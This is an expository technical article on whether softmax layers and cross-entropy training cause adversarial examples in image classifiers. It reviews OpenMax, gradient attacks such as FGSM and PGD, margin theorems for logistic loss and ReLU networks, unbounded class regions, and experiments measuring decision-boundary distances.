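# Softmax output layers as a cause of adversarial examples, and rejection of unknown inputs with OpenMax

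## What softmax does, and four claims about why it might cause adversarial examples

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or the thousand object categories in the ImageNet photo collection. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and most of these end in a *softmax* layer, which turns the network's raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. A network that is highly accurate on ordinary pictures can still fail on an *adversarial example*, a picture that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network gets it wrong. Researchers have offered many explanations. Some partly blame the softmax layer, which cannot output "none of these", or the training procedure used with it. They have built replacement layers that can output "unknown", of which OpenMax is the best known.

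### From raw scores to probabilities

For each class the network computes one raw score, the *logit*. Softmax exponentiates every logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. With n classes and logits z₁ to zₙ, class i gets the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

For example, a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and horse, might give an image the logits (2, 1, 0). Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the first row below.

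| Logits | Cat | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| (−10, −11, −12) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| (20, 10, 0) | more than 0.9999 | less than 0.0001 | almost 0 |

The image in the middle row scores far lower for every class and gets the same probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, because adding a constant to all of them multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. If a logit measures evidence for a class, then weak evidence for every class can give the same probabilities as moderate evidence for a cat. But training through softmax never fixes the overall level of the logits, so a low level doesn't necessarily mean weak evidence. In practice, the level does seem to carry information. Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) write in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage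 Open-Set Recognition* that the size of the logits is useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs, and that softmax discards it. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) cites earlier work on images in which the largest raw logit was better than the largest softmax probability at rejecting unknown classes.

In the bottom row, the gap between the top two logits is 10 instead of 1. Each extra unit multiplies the odds between the two classes by about 2.72, so a gap of 10 means odds of roughly 22,000 to one.

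To train the network, engineers feed it labelled images and adjust its internal weights to lower the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The image with logits (2, 1, 0) has a loss of 0.41 if it shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a horse. The trained network represents a probability distribution over labels, conditional on the input and, implicitly, on the correct label being on the network's list of labels. *SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on telling apart very similar categories, states both conditions by writing the output as p(y | x, y ∈ C), where y is the label, x is the image and C is the list.

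### Boundaries, attacks and attackers

A *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes, and the *margin* of an image is its distance to the nearest boundary. This distance can be between pixel values or between the features that the network computes in its later layers, and an image can have a large margin by one measure and a small margin by the other. An image with a small margin in pixel space has an adversarial example nearby.

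Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image, and for every network and image they tried, they found one that was hard to see. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. So the decision boundary is close to the images, but only in directions that random noise rarely takes.

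Arguments about softmax often conflate adversarial examples with *fooling images*, which are meaningless to people but which a network assigns to some class with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made such images by repeatedly applying random mutations and keeping the images the network scored highest. In fewer than 50 generations, they had patterns like television static that a digit classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. A fooling image is typically far from every real image and has no correct label, whereas an adversarial example is very close to a real image whose correct label is one of the network's classes.

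The simplest attack on a real image is the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker computes how the loss L changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, this single step gave a shallow softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) repeats smaller steps of this kind and, after each one, moves the image back inside a permitted set, such as all images in which no pixel has changed by more than ε. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from many random starting points and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, so they proposed it as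 a general test. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that researchers later showed FGSM, the one-step attack, underestimates worst-case vulnerability, so surviving FGSM alone is weak evidence that a defence works.

An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. A *black-box* attacker lacks them, and must either query the network or build adversarial examples on a substitute and hope that they transfer. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of small colour photographs that kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against black-box ones. An *adaptive* attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Adaptive attackers are the main concern for a layer such as OpenMax. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, found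 it less vulnerable than softmax to traditional attacks, but potentially just as vulnerable to attacks that directly manipulate the network's deep features.

### What removing softmax would change

Softmax preserves the order of the logits because the exponential function is increasing and every class shares the same denominator. The class with the largest logit therefore also has the largest probability. Removing the softmax layer from a trained network and picking the largest logit instead leaves every image's label unchanged. The decision boundaries and margins don't change either, so every adversarial example that worked before still works. Van den Bergh and colleagues make the same point about a family of scoring methods that engineers attach to trained networks. They say that accuracy on the known classes is identical as long as the method picks the class by the largest logit, or by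 any score that increases with it.

A softmax layer cannot cause adversarial examples just by being the last layer of a network. It can matter through training, because the loss is computed from its output and shapes the weights, or through the confidence that the network reports. Otherwise, the problem must be that the output has no entry for "unknown".

A *closed-set classifier* must assign every input to one of its training classes. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a model for cats and dogs, which is built on the implicit assumption that no other classes exist. *Open-set recognition* is the harder task of labelling the known classes correctly while rejecting inputs from any other. The set of unknown classes has no bound, so nobody can collect training examples of them all. In the set-up that *SmoothOperator* uses, the model must output both class probabilities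 and a score for whether the image belongs to any known class. A simple option is to use the largest softmax probability as this score and reject images that fall below a threshold. But images with logits (2, 1, 0) and (−10, −11, −12) have the same softmax probabilities, so any threshold either accepts both or rejects both.

### Four claims

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) lists softmax as one of several possible causes, along with the linearity of the networks, the geometry of the data, and features that help to predict the label but that tiny changes can flip. There are also several different arguments for blaming softmax, which writers often conflate. For instance, *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering* (2020) partly attributes the success of adversarial attacks to unjustified confidence at points very far from the training data,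 although adversarial examples are by construction very near the data. It helps to ask whether each claim is about wrong labels or only about confidence. Li and colleagues grade classifiers on accuracy and confidence separately, and give their worst grade, "misleading", to a classifier with low accuracy and high confidence under attack.

#### Claim 1: forced choice

One view is that classifiers go wrong because they have no "none of these" option. Bendale and Boult (2015) introduced OpenMax in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, which appeared at a conference in 2016. They call the softmax layer "a significant component of the problem because of its closed nature", and by "the problem" they mainly meant unknown classes and fooling images. For those inputs, the claim is about wrong labels, and it is nearly true by definition because every available label is wrong.

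This argument is much weaker for adversarial examples. Bendale and Boult show a photograph of a hammerhead shark, altered so that the network labels it a scuba diver. "Hammerhead" was already one of the network's classes, and an "unknown" answer would replace a wrong label with a refusal, which may be well worth having but is not the right label. They describe adversarial images as the harder challenge and left them out of their experiments.

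Li and colleagues' version is only about confidence. The probabilities must add up to one (the *one-sum constraint*) and there is no "don't know" class, so any probability an attack takes from the correct class must go to another named class.

#### Claim 2: small margins

One claim is that training with softmax and cross-entropy leaves images close to a decision boundary. People sometimes phrase this as "softmax pushes inputs toward a decision boundary", which is literally false, because softmax acts on logits the network has already computed and doesn't move the inputs. The claim concerns wrong labels, so it bears more directly than the others on adversarial examples in the strict sense. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) remarks that the boundary seems to lie close to almost every input image.

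The proposed mechanism is that the gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct class. If that class has probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to its logit has size 1 − p. For a cat image with logits (2, 1, 0), where the first is for cat, this is 0.335. At (20, 10, 0) it is about 0.00005, roughly seven thousand times smaller. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks with BANG*, call the result "evolutionary stalling". Once the network classifies a training image correctly, that image contributes little to later updates, which come mostly from images the network still gets wrong, so the image can stay near the boundary it has just crossed. The loss can also fall without any change in the margins. Doubling every logit, from (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0), cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14 but moves no boundary.

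Neither argument establishes how small the margins end up, because the pull never reaches zero, though a theorem shows that the margins are poor for some kinds of data. Rozsa and colleagues tested their idea by rescaling the gradients during training so that well-classified images counted for more. On handwritten digits, the success rate of FGSM fell from about 90% to under 5%. A second attack, which does not rely on gradients, still succeeded on more than 94% of the images, but it needed larger changes than before, which looks like a real gain in margin. The difference between the two attacks' success rates, however, suggests that some of the FGSM result may be *gradient masking*, where a defence seems to work because its gradients are no longer useful to the attacker, even though the adversarial examples still exist.

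*Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) argues that the loss spreads learned features thinly in feature space, and that dense clusters would make robust learning easier.

#### Claim 3: unbounded class regions

A closed-set network divides its whole input space among its classes, but real images fill only a tiny part of that space. Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis for their fooling images was that the region belonging to a class can be far larger than the part its training examples occupy, so a synthetic image can lie deep inside the region, far from any boundary and from any real picture. The table of logits illustrates why confidence grows there. In a linear classifier without constant terms, multiplying every pixel value by ten turns logits of (2, 1, 0) into (20, 10, 0), which raises the softmax probability of the top class.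 Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a similar result for a common type of deep network in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, but their theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, and real pixel values have a maximum.

Open-set researchers call the risk of giving a known label to an input far from all training data *open space risk*. The claim therefore concerns confident labels for inputs that mostly have no correct label, and it does not directly apply to a photograph of a lion with a few invisible changes.

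An experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues helps separate the effect of forced choice, softmax's requirement that the class probabilities add up to one, from other causes of confident errors. They fed 10,000 images of random noise to a digit classifier and counted an error whenever any class got a probability above 0.5. The error rate was 98.35% with a softmax layer and 68% with independent sigmoids, which score each class between 0 and 1 without requiring the scores to add up to one. Removing that requirement helped, but most of the false alarms remained. A network of radial basis functions, whose response fades with distance from learned centres, made no errors on the noise.

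#### Claim 4: amplification by the exponential

The last claim is that the exponential turns modest changes in the logits into near certainty. The arithmetic is correct, as the step from 0.665 to more than 0.9999 shows. But this can only explain confidence, because the exponential never changes which class ranks first. Most of the amplification may also happen before softmax is applied. Goodfellow and colleagues trace adversarial examples to the linear sums inside the network. With n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, moving each pixel by ε in the right direction shifts a linear score by εmn, which can be large when n is in the thousands.

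At the top of its range, softmax instead hides differences between logits. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, altered a photograph of an arctic fox in three ways. A standard network labelled all three versions "radio" with a confidence of 1, although their top logits were roughly 100, 500 and 4,000. No image in the ImageNet validation set had produced a logit above about 52, so checking the logits would have exposed all three altered images.

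The same saturation can distort tests of a defence, since a softmax output stuck at 1 has almost no gradient for an attacker to follow. *Strength in Numbers* (2018), which evaluates groups of networks that vote together, guards against this by leaving softmax out of the attack. It runs PGD directly on the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, which is negative exactly when the network misclassifies the image.

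## Proofs about cross-entropy training, margins and unbounded class regions

Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, proved that training a linear classifier on cross-entropy by gradient descent can produce a far smaller margin than the data allow. They consider two classes, where softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits, so the classifier needs only one score, s = w·x + b. The vector w holds one weight for each coordinate of the input x, and the *bias* b is a constant. A positive score means the first class. With y = +1 for the first class and y = −1 for the second, the cross-entropy loss of one example is log(1 + e^(−ys)), called the *logistic loss*.

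### The bias counts as a weight

If a flat boundary separates the two classes, this loss has no minimum, because scaling up w and b always lowers it. The weights keep growing throughout training, and only their direction converges. Nar and colleagues start from a theorem about this direction, which Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018. Gradient descent converges to the direction of the pair (w, b) with the smallest ‖w‖² + b² among all pairs that give every point a score of at least 1 on its own side.

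A point with a score of 1 is 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, whatever the value of the bias b. The largest margin therefore comes from minimising ‖w‖² without restricting the size of b, as a *support vector machine*, an older kind of linear classifier, does. Gradient descent on cross-entropy also keeps b small, as if it were another weight.

Suppose that the first class has a single training point at (21, 1) and the second has one at (19, 1). Only the first coordinate distinguishes them. The boundary with the largest margin is the vertical line at 20, given by w = (1, 0) and b = −20. Its margin is 1, and ‖w‖² + b² is 401. But w = (1, −10) and b = −10 also give the two points scores of 1 and −1, and reduce ‖w‖² + b² to 201. Training converges to this solution, whose margin is 1/√101, or about 0.10. The boundary passes halfway between the two points, but it is tilted so far that moving the first point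 from (21, 1) to (21, 1.1) is enough to reach it.

The training steps explain the tilt. Each step adds a multiple of (21, 1) to w and subtracts a multiple of (19, 1), with a larger multiple for whichever point the classifier is doing worse on. If everything starts at zero, the first two multiples are equal, so only the first weight grows. Both points then have positive scores because their first coordinates are large, which puts the second point on the wrong side. The steps that fix this subtract more of (19, 1) than they add of (21, 1), lowering the second weight and the bias by the same amount each time. The two must total −20 to place the boundary correctly, so each contributes −10.

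Nar and colleagues' Theorem 1 is the general version. It assumes that the data lie in an *affine subspace*, meaning a flat set such as a line or plane that need not pass through the origin. In every direction perpendicular to that set, all points of both classes have the same coordinate, written Δₖ for direction k. Let γ be the best possible margin and B the bias after training, rescaled so that the closest scores from opposite classes differ by 2. Then the margin after training is at most

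1 / √(1/γ² + B² · Σ Δₖ²).

In the example, γ = 1, B = −10 and the only constant coordinate has Δ = 1. The bound is therefore 1/√101, and training reaches it exactly.

Nar and colleagues infer that poor margins become more likely as the dimension of the data falls, since the sum then has more terms. This is an incomplete account of the theorem, because B is not a fixed number.

It also depends on the data and shrinks as the sum grows. The table keeps the first coordinates at 21 and 19 and varies the constant second coordinate.

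| Second coordinate of both points | Best margin | Margin after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.98 |

A value of 1 is the worst case. Adding more constant coordinates has the same effect as enlarging one, because only the sum of their squares matters. The problem therefore may not appear in a very low-dimensional dataset. Subtracting the average from the data, a routine step before training, moves the two points to (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and removes the problem.

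The bias causes the problem in this theorem, not the logarithm or the exponential in the loss. Nar and colleagues' remedy, *differential training*, keeps the logistic function but applies it to differences between points of opposite classes. For each pair the loss is log(1 + e^(−w·(x − x′))), with x from the first class and x′ from the second. The bias and the constant coordinates cancel in the subtraction. In the example the only difference is (2, 0), so the second weight never changes. They proved that gradient descent on this loss converges to the direction with the largest margin, after which one can place the boundary halfway between the classes.

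### Do the features of a deep network meet the conditions?

A deep network ends in a linear classifier whose inputs are the features from the last hidden layer, so Theorem 1 matters for deep networks if those features lie in a low-dimensional flat set away from the origin. Nar and colleagues' second result concerns the *rank* of the features, which is the number of independent directions they span. It assumes that the features are the output of a linear layer W whose entries all start at zero. Each gradient step on W then changes the features only along one fixed direction, so their rank is always at most 1. W does not need to start at zero if the layer before it ends in a squashing function such as tanh and training runs for long enough.

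This fits the theorem imperfectly. Features of rank 1 lie on a line through the origin, and the constant coordinate is zero in every direction perpendicular to that line, so the extra term in Theorem 1 vanishes and the bound equals the best margin. W also maps every image to that line, including altered ones, so an attacker can't push the features off it. Poor margins of the kind in the example require a flat set that does not contain the origin, and earlier layers through which an attacker can move the features out of that set.

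The features of real networks may well lie near such a flat set. Nar and colleagues trained a four-layer network with the *ReLU* function, which replaces negative values with zero, on two classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With gradient descent plus momentum, the features had rank 2, as they would if they lay on a line that misses the origin. With the Adam optimiser or with batch normalisation, 20 of the 84 principal components captured almost all of the variance. Neither measurement shows how far the flat set is from the origin, though, and the table above suggests that this distance makes a large difference.

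Newer measurements suggest that training does not always produce low rank. *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025) measured the rank of the logits rather than of the features. Ordinary training on 100 classes gave a rank of 99, one less than the number of classes. The same pattern would give a rank of 1 for two classes, so the low rank in a two-class experiment may be largely due to the number of classes. When the logits were small at the start of training, the rank fell to 59 or 72, depending on the network. On the thousand classes of ImageNet, it fell from 947 to 128 in one network. The same tendency appeared when softmax was combined with squared error instead of cross-entropy, so softmax and the scale of its inputs seem to matter more here than the choice of loss.

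A large margin between features also doesn't guarantee a large margin in input space, because the earlier layers may turn a tiny change in pixels into a big change in features. When Nar and colleagues applied the logistic version of differential training to a whole network, it failed to give a large margin in input space. They switched to a squared error on the differences, which did better in their CIFAR-10 experiment. They also concede that poor margins are "not peculiar to the cross-entropy loss". If the features occupy only a few directions, the loss doesn't constrain the weights in the remaining directions, and they expect other well-known losses to have the same problem.

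### Gradient descent and fragile networks

Later work studies networks with a hidden layer, where the bias b is no longer the only obstacle. This work is part of the study of *implicit bias*, the tendency of gradient descent to end up at some settings of the weights and not others when many fit the training data perfectly. This sense of "bias" is unrelated to the constant b. Most of the proofs concern *gradient flow*, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

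*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) builds on a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky. The theorem covers ReLU networks in which scaling all the weights and biases by a factor scales the output by some power of that factor. Once gradient flow classifies every training point correctly with a small enough loss, the weights converge in direction to a solution, or at least a candidate solution, of an optimisation problem. The problem is to minimise the sum of the squared weights and biases while giving every training point a score of at least 1 on its own side. People call this maximising the margin, but it is a margin in the space of weights. Maximising it also maximises the distance from the data to the boundary for a linear classifier without a bias, but the two goals can conflict for a network with a hidden layer.

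Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with d training points in d dimensions. Each point lies on its own axis, √d from the origin, and half the points belong to each class. When d = 100, one network that fits the data has a hidden neuron for each point, with a weight of 0.2 on that point's axis and a bias of −1. At a training point, its own neuron outputs 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, and the other 99 are well below their response threshold. An attacker has to move the point a distance of 5 before any other neuron responds.

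A second network uses weights of 0.1 and no biases. It also gives every training point a score of 1 on the correct side, since 0.1 × 10 = 1, but with smaller weights and biases, so it is the better solution to the margin problem. However, all the other neurons are now exactly at their thresholds. If the attacker adds 0.4 to each of the 50 coordinates that belong to the opposite class, 50 neurons respond with 0.04 each, which together contribute −2 and turn the score from 1 to −1. The total change has a length of only 2.8 however large d is, whereas the first network's protection grows with √d. As in the example with two points, large biases would protect the classifier, but minimising the weights and biases together discourages them.

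Their main theorem covers any m training points of length √d that are close enough to perpendicular to one another, as long as each class contains a sizable fraction of them. For such data, there is a network with one hidden layer that no change much smaller than √d can fool. But in every network that gradient flow can converge to, however many hidden neurons it has, a single change of length about √(d/m), added to the points of one class and subtracted from those of the other, flips the predicted label of every training point.

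The proof requires the number of training points, m, to be at most about d divided by the largest inner product between two points, which is only about √d for random data. In experiments on random data with up to d^1.5 points, more than the theorem allows, at least 92% of the points were at or near the minimum score, and one small change flipped the classification of all of those. But to get close to the training limit the theorem describes, Vardi and colleagues had to keep raising the learning rate until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, much further than anyone trains an ordinary classifier.

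Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result from training points to new ones. Their data come in k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. Gradient flow converges to a network that classifies new points well, but a change of length about √(d/k) flips the predicted label of almost all of them. The source of this figure is easier to see in a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of all the centres, with a minus sign for those in the second class, when the centres are exactly perpendicular. At the centre of a cluster the score has size d, and the weight vector has length √(kd), so the boundary is d/√(kd) = √(d/k) away. The classifier is sensitive to all k cluster directions, whereas a robust network would be sensitive to only one near any given point.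 Frei and colleagues point out that when the clusters are tight, fooling a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point would take a change of order √d.

The theorem applies to very high-dimensional data, and its conditions are strict. In 10,000 dimensions, they don't allow even one cluster if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. With a standard deviation of 0.01 and exactly perpendicular centres, they allow 26 clusters.

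### Is cross-entropy essential to these results?

Both papers cover the logistic loss, which is two-class cross-entropy, and the exponential loss e^(−ys), which involves no softmax or probabilities. The two losses have a similar tail: for points already on the correct side, they shrink exponentially with the score but never reach zero. The proofs therefore apply to cross-entropy but don't depend on probabilities adding up to one. They don't show whether a loss with a different tail would do better, because neither paper analyses one.

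Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) give a more direct answer in *Feature Averaging*, which compares two ways of training a network on the same kind of clustered data. They proved that with two-class labels and the logistic loss, gradient descent makes each hidden neuron respond to an average of the cluster centres in its class. The resulting network fails at input changes of order √(d/k), as Frei and colleagues also found. When Li, Pan and colleagues instead labelled each point by its cluster and trained a k-class network with softmax and cross-entropy, each neuron lined up with one centre. Adding up the cluster probabilities within each of the two original classes gives a two-class classifier that withstands changes of order √d, the best possible up to a constant.

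So softmax with cross-entropy can produce the robust solution, and in this proof softmax helps by suppressing the noise from other clusters, as the biases do in a robust network built by hand. The comparison does not isolate softmax, because the labels, the number of outputs and the arrangement of the neurons all change together. Detailed labels alone don't guarantee robustness. Li, Pan and colleagues construct a k-class network that has almost no training loss but is as fragile as the two-class one, and gradient descent avoids this network. Their proof requires d to be at least of order k¹⁰, but their experiments support the result under milder conditions. On handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, networks trained with ten labels resisted PGD better on a two-class task than networks trained with only two.

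Other changes that leave the output layer alone also help. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) replaced the ReLU in a network with one hidden layer by a polynomial version of it. The neurons then tended to learn the individual cluster centres, and the trained networks were much more robust. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (2023) describes a related result by Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi for data in a low-dimensional subspace through the origin. Training gives a network that is fragile to changes perpendicular to the subspace, and smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights make it less fragile. The choice of loss hardly matters here, because a gradient step on any loss changes each first-layer weight vector by a combination of the training inputs, which lies in the subspace. The perpendicular part of each weight vector therefore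 stays at its random starting value unless a penalty shrinks it.

The exponential tail of the loss affects how fast training converges. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network of two ReLU neurons trained with the exponential loss on two points, at −1 and 1. Gradient descent converges to the best boundary, which is at 0, but the distance from the best margin shrinks only like 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. Convergence is slow because the gradients fade as the scores grow, so the weights grow only logarithmically. With the usual starting values, the boundary begins at 0, moves away because the two neurons start with unequal weights, and then slowly returns.

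Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow, and it is for the last percent of the margin. In about a tenth of their successful runs, coming within 0.01 of the best margin would take something like e¹⁰⁰ steps. But a typical run of that kind comes within 0.1 in a few hundred thousand steps, and a margin of 0.9 out of a possible 1 is far larger than the margins of real image classifiers. They argue that the same slowness is likely in large networks, but their proof doesn't cover those. They also note that researchers have already found faster methods for linear classifiers that keep the loss and change the step size.

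*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss on the worst permitted change to each input, where every coordinate may move by up to a fixed amount. Gradient descent tends towards the direction with the largest margin against those changes. The logistic loss is evidently compatible with a robust classifier when the training examples include such changes.

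### Class regions without an outer edge

The remaining proofs concern the shape of a classifier's class regions. *Geometric Universality of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (Zou, Su and colleagues, 2018) considers the final layer of typical ImageNet networks, which turns 2,048 or 4,096 features into 1,000 logits. Because there are more features than logits, the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. Moving the features any distance in such a direction leaves the probabilities the same, so every class region extends to infinity.

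Zou and colleagues call these "adversarial directions", a slightly misleading name because moving along one never changes the label. To connect them to adversarial examples, they conjecture that a tiny change to an image of one class can usually move its features to a point that differs from the features of an image of another class only along these directions. They don't prove this conjecture, and it depends on the earlier layers rather than the last one. The directions come from the linear map before softmax, so independent sigmoids on the same logits would have them too. The result also assumes that features can take any value, but ReLU features are never negative.

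*Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*, by Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu, describes the regions more precisely. In a final layer without biases, the logit of class k is the inner product of the features with a weight vector Wₖ. Adding the same vector v to every Wₖ changes all the logits equally, so softmax gives the same probabilities. Hess and colleagues choose v so that the vectors Zₖ = Wₖ + v all have the same length, which is possible when there are enough features and the weight vectors are in general position. Among vectors of equal length, the one with the largest inner product with the features is also the nearest to them, so the network assigns each input to the class whose *centroid* Zₖ is closest to the input's features. The regions are cones that start at the origin of feature space and widen without end.

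Only the rule for assigning points comes from k-means, a standard method for grouping data. In k-means, a centroid is the average of the points in its group. Here, it is computed from the weights instead and can have negative coordinates, which ReLU features never have. A point far from its centroid is therefore not necessarily far from the training data.

Within a cone, the softmax confidence depends on the direction and length of the feature vector, not on its distance to the centroid. With two classes whose centroids are (1, 0) and (0, 1), an input with features (1, 0) has logits (1, 0) and a confidence of 0.73. An input at (10, 0), nine units from the centroid, has a confidence of 0.99995. Hess and colleagues propose a *Gauss confidence*, the exponential of minus the squared distance to the centroid, with the centroids now set to class averages. It is 1 at the centroid and practically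 zero at (10, 0). Since these values needn't add to one across classes, an outlier can score close to zero for every class.

Hess and colleagues also argue that mapping inputs far from their centroids makes a network less robust. Their Theorem 2 gives a minimum size for any change that moves an input from class k to class l. This minimum is the distance between the centroids Zₖ and Zₗ, minus the distance from the original features to Zₖ, minus the distance from the altered features to Zₗ, all divided by a constant that limits how strongly the earlier layers can magnify a change. The theorem guarantees robustness when both inputs are near their centroids. When they are far away, the minimum is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing, but it doesn't show that such inputs are fragile. In the example, the boundary is the diagonal between the axes. The point (1, 0) is 0.7 from it and (10,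 0) is 7.1 from it, so the remote point must move ten times as far to cross. Some of that advantage may disappear in pixel space, because a network can make its features ten times longer by magnifying every change tenfold.

Hein and colleagues extended the argument from features to inputs with a theorem about ReLU networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and an input that keeps being scaled up eventually enters a linear region that it never leaves. From there on, the gaps between logits generally grow in proportion to the scale, and the largest softmax probability approaches 1. The two-point classifier with w = (1, −10) and b = −10 behaves in the same way. It correctly gives (19, 1) a score of −1, but it gives ten times that input, (190, 10), a score of 80, which puts it in the other class with a probability within about 10⁻³⁵ of 1.

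Unbounded class regions are a good explanation of fooling images, though the proof applies to them only by analogy because pixel values are limited. Adversarial examples depend on where the boundary runs near a particular image, which has little to do with how far the regions extend. In the two-point example, the vertical line at 20 has the largest possible margin, yet it also creates two infinite regions. Conversely, a classifier could confine each class to a thin shell around its training images and label everything else "unknown". It would have no unbounded class regions and would reject almost all fooling images, but a tiny change would be enough to push a real image out of its shell.

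### What a "don't know" answer changes

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) gave a different kind of proof, which relies on high-dimensional geometry and doesn't depend on how the classifier was trained. Suppose a region covers at least half of a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 photograph. At most about a millionth of the sphere lies farther than 0.1 from that region. If a classifier divides the whole sphere among its classes, at most one class can cover more than half of it. For any other class, the rest of the sphere covers at least half, so almost every point in that class's region is within 0.1 of a point with a different label.

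Real images aren't spread evenly over a sphere. The proof accounts for this by multiplying the exceptional fraction by the class's highest density relative to an even spread. If cat images are concentrated in a tiny part of the space, this factor can be so large that the proof no longer guarantees anything.

The proof also assumes that every point gets a class label. If the classifier can answer "don't know", the named classes might cover only a small part of the sphere, with a wide "don't know" region between them. Almost every point in a sufficiently spread-out class is still close to the edge of that class's region, but crossing the edge may now lead to a refusal instead of a wrong label. An attacker could still make the classifier reject a picture of a cat with a very small change, but getting it to label the picture a dog might take a much larger one.

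## Observations of trained networks, with and without a softmax layer

The theorems concern simple networks and idealised data, so they can't show how close ordinary training leaves real images to a decision boundary. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* tracks this distance during training. The researchers trained networks with cross-entropy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes). After each *epoch*, or pass through the training images, they estimated the average margin in pixel space with an attack called DeepFool. DeepFool approximates the network as linear around the current image, moves the image to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The true margin can't be larger than the total distance moved, but it may be smaller.

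The margins were very small before training, jumped in the first epoch, and then declined, even in late epochs when accuracy was barely improving. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the margins were about the same for training and test images, and because they also fell while the test error was still decreasing.

The researchers then replaced half of the images in every training batch with adversarial examples made by PGD, keeping the same architectures and cross-entropy loss. On Fashion-MNIST the margins now fell only slightly after the first epoch. On MNIST they rose, and were nearly twice as large as after ordinary training.

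These results support the factual part of claim 2, that training with softmax and cross-entropy on ordinary images leaves them close to a boundary. They don't show that the loss is the cause, because every network in the study used the same one. The researchers suggest that because cross-entropy penalises mistakes, training moves the boundary towards misclassified images, and an image that the boundary has only just passed is still close to it. This resembles the "evolutionary stalling" that Rozsa and colleagues proposed. Misclassified images did lie closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and most had also been misclassified in the previous epoch. But margins fell among correctly classified images generally, by more than the newly corrected ones could account for. The suggested mechanism would also apply to any other loss that penalises mistakes.

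### The boundary is close in many directions

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, asked how many directions lead to a nearby boundary. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest change that would alter the image's label, then for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on until they had 50 perpendicular directions. The table gives the accuracy of a standard network and an adversarially trained one after changes of various lengths. A length of 0.5 is equivalent to changing each pixel value by about two brightness levels out of 255.

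| Length of change | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |

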